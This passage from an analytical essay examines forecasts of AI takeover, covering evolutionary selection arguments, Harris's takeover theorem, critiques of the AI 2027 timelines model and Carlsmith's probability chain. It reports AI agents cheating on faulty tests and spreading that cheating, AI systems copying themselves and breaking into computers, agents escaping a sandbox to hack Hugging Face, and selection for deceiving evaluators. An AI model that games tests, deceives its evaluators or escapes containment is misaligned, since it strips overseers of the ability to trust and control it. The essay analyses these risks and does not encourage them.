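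In Hendrycks's mechanism, though, competition could push companies to select dangerous systems even if none escapes. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early fears that competition would erode its standards.

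These cases refute the claim that competition always erodes safety. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a plane crash is hard to hide and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI that breaks the law without getting caught may please its owner and harm somebody else. Boudry and Friederich also mention analysts who think excessive safety rules have held back the growth of nuclear power. If those analysts are right, regulators made nuclear power safer by lowering its fitness, which works only while nobody else is free to spread a cheaper and riskier version.

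The paper ends with its own long-range forecast, that natural selection may be losing its importance on Earth. People have gradually replaced blind selection with deliberate choice, first in farming and then in much of culture, and superintelligent AIs would presumably plan their own development too. This forecast is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks's, though both start from the same three conditions. Boudry and Friederich call theirs speculative, and they also write that nobody can predict exactly which selective pressures will shape future AI systems. That caveat applies equally to both forecasts.

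### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces in *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control.

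Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the paper at length and equates its distinction with the one he and Friederich had drawn between domesticated and feral. A standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolve without anyone setting the programs a goal, followed by parasites of the parasites, but Tierra runs inside a closed sandbox.

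Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result. Some of the modifications improve the agents' ability to modify themselves. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores on two sets of coding problems that people chose. That seems right about the experiment, but agents can do well on tests people chose and still have traits people did not want. In Vaid's experiments, people also wrote the tests, and agents passed a faulty one by cheating.

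The two sides also disagree about how well the comparison with farm animals works. Breeders select cows for milk and maize for cob size, which has little effect on whether people can control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues argue that this closes the gap in ability that makes control possible. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. However, a chess program has no information about the person running it, so it is weak evidence about systems that can write code, use the internet and identify what their operators are testing for.

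Many people may also be doing the selecting, because anyone can copy and modify a model with downloadable weights. Even if the developer selects for docility, others may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval dog breeding, in which thousands of people with different tastes made dogs more varied rather than uniformly vicious. He classes an AI bred by criminals as domesticated because it serves human purposes, even if bad ones. That fits his definition, but the classification may not matter to people who want to know whether AI will harm them.

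Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry*, their answer to a shorter version of Boudry's essay, that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, testers who try it 10,000 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true and risky, but points out that animal breeders worked this way for thousands of years before anyone understood genes. That precedent is less reassuring if a single AI failure could do far more damage than a single dangerous dog.

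Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that society should not wait for certainty when the worst outcome is its own collapse. Boudry objects that the same principle has led people to reject nuclear power and genetically modified crops, causing many deaths and much illness. Whoever is right, precaution does not make the forecast more reliable, because it is a reason to act without a reliable one.

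### Control of reproduction

All three parties agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction." Whoever controls reproduction can also set many of the pressures, so the three parties' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about who will have that control.

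A small model shows how much depends on it. Suppose that selfish AI systems leave 5% more copies than docile ones when nobody interferes, because they are harder to switch off. Where people supervise copying, they find and delete 10% of the selfish systems each round. If people supervise a fraction c of all copying, and systems move freely between supervised and unsupervised places, the fitness of selfish systems relative to docile ones is:

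1.05 × (1 − 0.10c)

This equals 1 when c, the share of copying that people supervise, is about 48%. Starting from equal shares, selfish systems fall to 7% of the population after 200 rounds if c is 60%, but rise to 83% if c is 40%. Hendrycks and Boudry could agree on every fitness in this example and still make opposite forecasts, because Hendrycks expects c to fall and Boudry does not, so measuring the 5% and the 10% more precisely would not settle their disagreement. If systems cannot move between supervised and unsupervised places, selfish ones will win in the unsupervised part however small it is, so the forecaster also has to predict how fast that part will grow.

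The 10% may not last either. Müller and colleagues compare containment to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria unless they kill every one. In the example, a selfish variant that supervisors never detect keeps its full advantage of 5%. It would grow from 0.1% of the population to half in about 142 rounds, even if people supervised all copying. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", perhaps for this reason. But such a variant would first have to appear, and Boudry argues that developers currently respond to signs of deception by retraining their models, which makes deception a disadvantage.

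"Control of reproduction" can also mean two things. *Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies evolving robots by whether people help select the parents and, separately, by whether people help make the offspring. The same distinction is useful for software. Boudry and Friederich argued that AI was still domesticated because GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. AI systems now do a substantial and growing share of the work of designing their successors, as Harris notes, so people have already given up part of their control over what the offspring are like. But people still mostly decide which offspring get computing power.

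That could change if AI systems obtained computing power for themselves. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do it. A reader commenting on Boudry's post mentions a recent incident in which agents running OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These cases are strong evidence that AI systems can obtain computing power for themselves, but weaker evidence that evolution in the wild is about to start, since escaped systems would also have to leave copies that vary and that survive people's attempts to delete them.

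Boudry thinks that someone will probably release self-replicating AI eventually, by accident or on purpose, and he supports a ban. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently. So the disagreement is less about whether people will ever lose control of some AI systems than about what share of all AI those systems will make up.

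Nobody publishes a figure that would let a forecaster estimate that share. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators will find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems difficult to use until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The debate also concentrates on copies of AI systems, although practices can spread between systems that never reproduce. Vaid controlled which models ran, and their weights never changed, yet cheating still spread between agents. A company could keep c at 100% for its models and still have little control over the memes that pass between them.

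### Genes, culture and the leash

Boudry supports the idea of an arms race without a winner by saying that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. An earlier dispute about ordinary culture concerned the same point. The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote in 1978 that genes hold culture on a leash. In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014) used the Price equation to work out how genes could constrain culture in this way.

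They apply the equation separately to genes and to culture. A cultural trait spreads if its holders pass it on to many people, even if they have few children. Priestly celibacy is the obvious example. But if a trait leads people to have fewer children, those less susceptible to it will leave more descendants. Selection on genes should therefore make later generations better at resisting such traits, and in the long run culture cannot differ too much from what benefits genes.

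Tyler replied that hosts do go extinct. Natural selection can favour resistance without producing it in time, and the Price equation does not guarantee that the host will survive. The equation holds whichever side is right, so it cannot be used on its own to settle the dispute. To get a forecast from it, each side has to add assumptions about how quickly people's genes can respond and what the culture depends on.

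The genetic response is very slow. With the 5% advantage from the first worked example, a gene that makes people resist a harmful meme would take about 2,350 years to spread from 1% to half of the population, and the meme could change thousands of times in that period. People also learn to resist bad ideas within their own lifetimes, which is much faster, but this restraint on memes comes from culture rather than genes.

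Whether the parasite depends on a single host species may matter even more. A parasite that can live in only one species usually dies out with it, or becomes too rare to spread before the last hosts die, but a parasite with a second host can survive the loss of the first. A fungus that has helped to wipe out dozens of amphibian species survives in others that tolerate it. Memes used to depend on human brains for nearly everything except storage. If machines can copy, select and carry out memes, and can also build and power more machines, those memes have a second host. The leash could then fail in the future even if El Mouden and colleagues are right about all human culture so far. As in Butler's letter of 1863, the outcome depends on whether machines will be able to reproduce without people.

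### Programs that design programs

Even if people keep control of reproduction, they may not be able to predict which kind of AI will prevail. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, according to which populations adapt at a rate proportional to their variation. But the theorem holds only if copying is perfect, and an AI that designs its successor may produce something with little in common with itself. Harris's model of self-designing AI allows for such successors.

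The model is an infinite tree with a single program at its root. Each program branches to the successors it might design, each with its own probability, and those successors branch in turn. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to its offspring. In the standard biological model, mutations can be reversed and the population settles into a stable mix of types, but in Harris's tree the population never returns to an earlier program. This assumption is reasonable because there are so many possible programs. The number of programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

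To see how a lineage grows, start with one unit of a program. If its fitness is 1.2, it leaves 1.2 units of offspring, which are divided among its possible successors according to their probabilities. The same thing happens in every later generation. After t generations, the lineage's total size is the product of its mean fitness in each generation so far:

Z(t) = f₀ × f₁ × … × fₜ₋₁

The lineage exponent, g, is the growth factor per generation that the lineage approaches in the long run:

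g = the limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t increases

Each generation multiplies a lineage's size by its mean fitness, so an ordinary average of fitness can be misleading. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1.5 and 0.6 shrinks by 10% every two generations, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Its exponent is about 0.95, although the ordinary average is 1.05, which suggests growth.

Harris then proves a takeover theorem. Divide all the programs into two groups, S and T. Suppose that S eventually grows at least as fast as bᵗ and that T grows no faster than aᵗ, where b is greater than a. The share of T is then at most:

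1 ÷ (1 + (b/a)ᵗ)

This approaches zero, so S takes over. For instance, if b is 1.10 and a is 1.05, T makes up less than 0.01% of the population by generation 200.

If two lineages have the same exponent, the exponent doesn't determine whether one will displace the other. One lineage might have a constant fitness of 1 and another a fitness of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. Both exponents are 1, but the second lineage shrinks to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original size, and its share goes to zero.

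A program's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because its descendants are only some of its ancestor's descendants. In one of Harris's examples, the root has a fitness of 1 and its two possible successors have 1.5 and 0.5. Each later step raises or lowers fitness by half as much as the step before. The descendants of the better successor can approach a fitness of 2, while those of the worse one can approach only 1. A bad step at any point therefore rules out long-run success, and the only lineage that lasts is the one that improves at every step.

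### The early leader that loses

In that example, a fitter program also has better prospects than a less fit one of the same generation, but this is not true in general. Suppose that lineages A and B start at the same size. Lineage A grows by a factor of 1.20 per generation for 20 generations, then by 1.05 once its designers reach the limits of their approach. Lineage B doesn't grow for the first 20 generations, then grows by a factor of 1.10 per generation.

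After 20 generations, A is about 38 times as large as B (1.20²⁰). From then on, B gains on A by a factor of about 1.048 per generation (1.10 ÷ 1.05). B catches up when 1.048ⁿ reaches about 38, which happens about 78 generations after the change (ln 38.3 ÷ ln(1.10/1.05)).

| Generation | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% |
| 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 98 | 50% | 50% |
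| 150 | 8% | 92% |
| 200 | 1% | 99% |

By the takeover theorem, B prevails in the long run because its exponent is 1.10 and A's is 1.05. The first 20 generations don't affect either exponent, but they are all that a forecaster at generation 20 has seen. That record fits this future as well as one in which A keeps growing by 1.20 forever, and counting more copies, or counting them more accurately, would not help to tell the two apart. In the two-channel example, a change in the environment reversed the forecast. Here, the reversal comes from the traits of each lineage's descendants, and it can happen even if people's rule for allocating computing power stays the same.

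A forecaster with access to the programs could also run both lineages ahead of time in isolation and see what they design. That might work if a generation takes an hour, but if each generation requires months of training, the test run would take about as long as the period it was meant to forecast.

Once the change has happened, it shows up in growth rates much sooner than in shares. Ten generations later, A's share has fallen only from 97% to 96%, but anyone measuring growth can see that B is now growing faster. The forecaster could then predict that B will overtake A, provided neither rate changes again.

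Sometimes there is no exponent to predict. Harris describes a single line of programs whose fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks that rapidly get longer, such as 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 generations. The average growth factor per generation is about 1.74 after the first two blocks, 1.04 after the third and 1.99 after the fourth. It never settles, for the same reason as with the three memes that dominated in ever longer turns. If a group's growth fluctuates like this, it may nearly take over infinitely many times while its rival keeps coming back, so even a 99% share would not prove that a takeover was permanent.

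### The price of a guarantee

In this model, fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and at least a fraction η (the Greek letter eta) of each program's offspring are locked copies. Harris calls the second condition η-locking. A locked copy keeps the original's fitness and produces only further locked copies.

The proof uses the takeover theorem. For any fitness level slightly below the maximum, some program will eventually exceed it, and that program's locked copies will keep growing at the same rate forever. Programs below that level grow more slowly. Unlocked programs above it lose at least a fraction η of their offspring to locked copies in each generation, which slows the growth in their number. The locked copies above the level therefore take over, and since the level can be arbitrarily close to the maximum, mean fitness approaches the maximum.

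Mean fitness can fluctuate for ever under the weaker assumption that each program has at least a chance η of producing a successor as fit as itself, but no locked copies. Harris proves only that the long-run average growth factor will be at least η times the maximum fitness. If η is 1% and the maximum is 2, the guaranteed factor is only 0.02.

Locking would reverse the result for lineages A and B. If 10% of A's offspring in the first 20 generations had been locked copies, those copies would have kept growing by a factor of 1.20 per generation. A's exponent would then have been at least 1.20, and B, which never exceeds 1.10, could not have won. So the forecast depends on whether anyone keeps the old versions, which is partly up to people.

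Developers can easily keep an old version by saving its weights, but keeping its fitness constant is much harder. Harris assumes that the computing power allotted to a program's offspring depends only on the program, but in practice it also depends on which other programs are available and what users want. OpenAI still had GPT-4o after retiring it, but a saved copy leaves no offspring if nobody runs it.

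The theorem also depends on the upper limit on fitness. Without it, mean fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values at some times, but a new program can appear that outgrows all the earlier locked copies and also designs many failures. With η at 10%, programs with a fitness of zero could repeatedly make up nearly 90% of the population. Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't limit how long the fittest designs take to appear, which could be ten generations or a million.

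High fitness may not be good for people either. Harris considers a program whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. If the two evolve independently and both assumptions hold, selection drives both to their maximum. This supports Hendrycks, but only if deception increases fitness. If evaluators usually detect it and withdraw computing power, as Boudry believes developers do now, deception lowers fitness and the result supports the opposite conclusion. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, which would remove the reward for fooling people but not the reward for exploiting flaws in the tests.

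The tree also leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic competition, and designs that combine parts of several earlier ones. Boudry and Friederich's point about tangled lines of descent applies to the last of these. If B's designers could copy whatever made A grow so quickly at first, later programs would descend from both lineages, and there would no longer be a clear answer to which one wins.

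## Judging takeover scenarios with dates and probabilities

An argument about selection can show, at best, the direction of change. Anyone who has to act on it also wants to know how soon the outcome would arrive and how likely it is, and some forecasters have given dates and probabilities. Most of these depend on inputs the forecasters had to guess, so we can test them by changing the guesses and seeing how much the forecasts change.

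### Joy's warning and society's response

Joy (2000) warned in the Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) could make people an endangered species. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was not opposed to technology, but he worried about these three because their products might copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon takes the resources of a state, while a single accident or malicious person could release a replicator. Joy thought society had "no plan, no control, no brakes".

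In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) replied that Joy had extrapolated from the technologies alone and ignored how people would respond to them. They compared him to Malthus, who assumed that the population would double every 25 years and so expected it to grow 256-fold by 2000, when it actually grew about sixfold. They also pointed to genetically modified crops, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until consumers, protesters and regulators intervened. They argued that replicators depend on their surroundings, and that the first artificial ones would be so fragile that people could control them by controlling the special environments they needed.

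So far, no self-replicating robot or nanomachine has escaped anyone's control. But Brown and Duguid also relied on a forecast about technology that now looks wrong. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills or common sense of a five-year-old, and they cited a 2000 conference where robotics experts rated the possibility of robots displacing people at zero on a scale from zero to five. Language models now hold conversations and write software. Society's response to genetically modified crops was also more limited than it looked in 2001. Few farmers in the European Union grow them, but farmers elsewhere plant about 200 million hectares.

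Brown and Duguid were right that a forecast is incomplete without society's response, but that response is hard to include because it consists of decisions nobody has made yet.

### What AI 2027 is for

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much more specific than Joy's essay. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own programming in early 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. The story has two endings, and whether the AI kills everyone depends on what the government does.

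Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, helped write the scenario AI 2027. When they launched it, they wrote that they were highly uncertain and hoped it would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". Its website compares the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. A detailed scenario also lets its writers check later how far events have kept up with it.

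AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects reports in several newspapers that *AI 2027*'s authors had confidently predicted superhuman AI in 2027 and later backed down. They had thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years, but even the most likely year can be improbable. If an event has a 15% chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in each later year, 2027 is the best single guess but has an 85% chance of being wrong. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work) was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

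### How the model reaches a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the model behind the scenario's opening. The model predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The definition also requires that the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers.

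Their simpler method extrapolates a measurement called the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If an AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour. The model needs four main inputs:

- The time horizon in early 2025, which was 15 minutes.
- The time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was ten years of work and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
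- The time that the horizon takes to double, with a median of 4.5 months.
- The shape of the curve. Both gave a 40–50% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a similar chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take longer.

The program then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than in public, and speeds up the whole timeline to account for AI's help with research. It repeats the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges that the forecasters chose, and so produces a spread of dates.

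We can reproduce the core of the calculation by hand. With 2,000 working hours in a year, ten years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, which takes just over 16 doublings. Before any of the adjustments, the medians give these waiting times from March 2025:

| Time horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
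| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

For Lifland's threshold, the choice of curve moves the date by three years, from the spring of 2031 to the spring of 2028.

The second method, which the authors preferred, starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. It then adds the time needed to close a list of gaps between those problems and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without immediate feedback. The forecasters estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months, Jurkovic's to 33, and those from forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who used the same list, to 75. The final medians from this method were 2028, 2027 and 2032, respectively.

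Some of that difference comes from the time allowed for gaps that nobody had thought of. Jurkovic allowed three months, Lifland five and a half, and FutureSearch almost 15. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that similar forecasts have failed before because people discovered new gaps after AI closed the old ones. If so, an estimate for unknown gaps should depend on how many such surprises there have been, and none of the forecasters had a good count.

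### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code. The most serious objection in titotal (2025), *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, concerns the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

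The curve therefore passes every possible threshold by about the end of 2028. Raising Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder a thousandfold, to a horizon of 10,000 years, delays the arrival date by only about five months. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last was a guess, and the original program used 10% in every run instead of drawing the value from a range. At 5%, Lifland's figure of 37 months would become 51, and at 15% it would become 28.

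METR's record had only 11 data points, which is too few to choose between curves. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. Six more curves, each with a plausible story behind it, gave dates for the superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to never. The critique also lists factors the model leaves out, including investment, regulation, data supply and the number of talented researchers.

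Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted several corrections and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He agreed that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary but defended the idea of acceleration, since going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years probably requires fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. He also argued that a forecaster has to estimate important factors even when there is no data on them, and that theirs was the least bad model available. Someone who ruled out the accelerating curve but accepted the rest, he added, would still get more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. (A reader had already tried setting its probability to about zero because it looked suspicious, according to *The practical value of flawed models*.)

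I think titotal is right about the evidence. The data did not determine the curve, so the model's output was mostly a careful record of its authors' judgement. Lifland's reply is still a good answer to anyone who would extend METR's trend at a constant rate and call the result objective, because constant growth is also an assumption.

One of titotal's complaints was that the formula for AI's help with research, run backwards, implied that AI had sped up progress since 2022 far more than Jurkovic himself believed. The cause was a bug in the formula, which the authors disclosed in December 2025. In their example, research halfway to the superhuman coder should have been going 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug had moved the median date by about nine months.

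### Revisions and self-scoring

The forecasters' dates have moved both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 from the end of 2022. By January 2026 it was December 2030, and Lifland's had moved to 2035. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

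*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the forecast of $18 billion. Scores on a standard programming test reached 74.5% in mid-2025, behind the forecast of 85%. In the scenario, the leading company, OpenBrain, was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the paper puts the real lead at no more than two months.

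They converted the pace into a new date by stretching the scenario's timeline. The scenario had AI going from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This correction is sensible if events are following the scenario at a slower pace, but it can't account for an event that the scenario doesn't include.

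The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and counting every prediction equally raises the average to 75%. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%. It also recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey showed no increase in public attention to AI. Both predictions were about society's response, which Brown and Duguid said technological forecasters neglect.

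These scores are better than an uninformed guess, which counts against the strongest form of the intractability thesis for forecasts one or two years ahead. They do not test the dramatic part of the scenario, because its superhuman coder is due in March 2027 and everything about takeover comes later.

The August update kept the time horizon and added two measures, the leading AI company's revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him almost the same date for the automated coder. But he estimated the inputs for all three himself, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had worked separately.

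The authors also decided that their forecasts would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This makes the forecasts clearer, but anyone who wants to know what will happen has to account for possible intervention. Assuming no intervention, Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If there is a 50% chance of a serious slowdown, and a slowdown would cut the chance of an automated coder by then to 20%, the overall chance is 40%.

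### Inputs that outsiders cannot see

Forecasters outside AI companies also have to guess at facts that people inside already know and that the companies could publish.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is one example. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that secrecy about training compute made it hard to tell whether anyone had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X in December that people often overestimated the compute used to train Anthropic's models. He added that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

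An error like this can change a forecast even when everyone agrees on how capable the models are. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms made a company's training ten times as effective last year. One forecaster thinks computing power contributed a factor of five and algorithms a factor of two, while another thinks the reverse. If a chip shortage then stops the growth in computing power, the first expects the next hundredfold gain to take 6.6 years and the second expects it to take 2.9.

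The error also matters for policy. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that several proposals for controlling AI, including one by the AI Futures Project, rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less computing power than regulators thought, more unmonitored clusters could train one. A reply notes that, given the word "most", the strongest Claude models could still have used more.

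Outsiders also can't see the best models. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, based on more than two dozen sources. Charts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, support this claim for Anthropic. They include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The August model had therefore stayed internal for at least three months, while Lifland and Jurkovic's median for the gap was 1.2 months, though their 80% range, which went up to six months, covered it.

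"Uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, may now be the most important hidden input. In the August update's simplest model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace the programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months and that the automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

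He treated 1.04, a figure from a METR study of programmers, as roughly a lower bound on present uplift. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Months to reach 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 2 | 21 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | autumn 2027 |

Disagreement about the present is enough to make the three dates differ by up to two and a half years.

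Companies can reduce this kind of uncertainty by publishing more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. If other companies did the same, forecasters would have a better starting point but would still have to guess the shape of the curve.

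### Multiplying probabilities

A superhuman coder is only an early step towards a machine takeover. A forecaster can estimate the chance of the whole sequence by splitting it into steps, estimating the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he completed in 2021. His estimates were for the period up to 2070:

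| Step | Probability, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, acts and understands its situation at a high level | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking unintended power are much harder to build than attractive ones that seek it | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
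| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Splitting a takeover scenario into steps makes disagreements easier to locate, but small differences at each step compound. Six steps with a probability of 0.7 each give about 12% overall, while 0.6 each gives about 5% and 0.8 about 26%. A forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic or optimistic at every step can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more. If the errors at different steps are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical error of 0.1 per step would usually put the answer between about 8% and 17%. But a forecaster's general attitude to AI probably influences every step, so the range of 5% to 26% is more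 realistic.

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report, and the reviewers who put their own numbers on the steps in his argument reached overall probabilities from less than 0.001% to more than 75%.

People also forget to condition each step on the earlier ones, a mistake the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. The reasoning was flawed, though one success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fourth should be higher. With probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the product would have been 14%.

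### Routes that nobody has listed

A chain of steps gives the probability of only one route to an outcome. Carlsmith's route requires AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes. Machines could also come to run most of culture without any system seeking power, because competing companies and governments hand over one decision after another. Harmful practices might spread between AI agents, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments. A takeover could also happen in a way nobody has described.

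If Carlsmith's route has a 5% chance of leading to takeover and three other routes have 5% each, all independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In practice the routes overlap, because all of them probably require highly capable AI. If they do, and Carlsmith's 65% estimate for that first step is right, the combined chance cannot exceed 65%.

A takeover estimate will be too low if it leaves out a possible route and too high if it leaves out a necessary step. Brown and Duguid accused Joy of leaving out a step, because his replicators could destroy humanity only if every attempt to contain them failed. The two errors may not cancel out, because a forecaster who keeps adding detail to one story will find more necessary steps and lower the estimate each time, while still giving the missing routes a probability of zero.

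### Whether governments should use the numbers

In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past cases, as car insurers do; calculating from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth; and personal judgement. For human extinction caused by AI, we have no similar past cases and no well-tested theory, so only personal judgement is left.

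Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can tell whose judgement to trust, since the usual scoring rules hardly penalise people who exaggerate small risks. If an event's true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% is ten times too high but adds only 0.00008 to the expected squared error. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, over a hundred times as much. Finally, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which a stranger's hunch does not provide.

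The usual reply is that a government which refuses to use a number still acts as if it had one. Suppose that a safety measure costs $100 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster that the government values at $100 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if:

probability of disaster > $100 billion ÷ ($100 trillion × 0.5) = 0.2%

Officials who reject the measure because the probability is unknown are acting as though it were below 0.2%. Calling the risk "speculative" only makes that assumption harder to notice.

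This reply is correct if the government knows the measure would halve the risk. If the measure might do nothing, or make matters worse by concentrating AI in a few hands, a better estimate of the danger won't settle the question. The reply also shows that officials often don't need a precise probability, since they only need to judge whether it is above or below the threshold.

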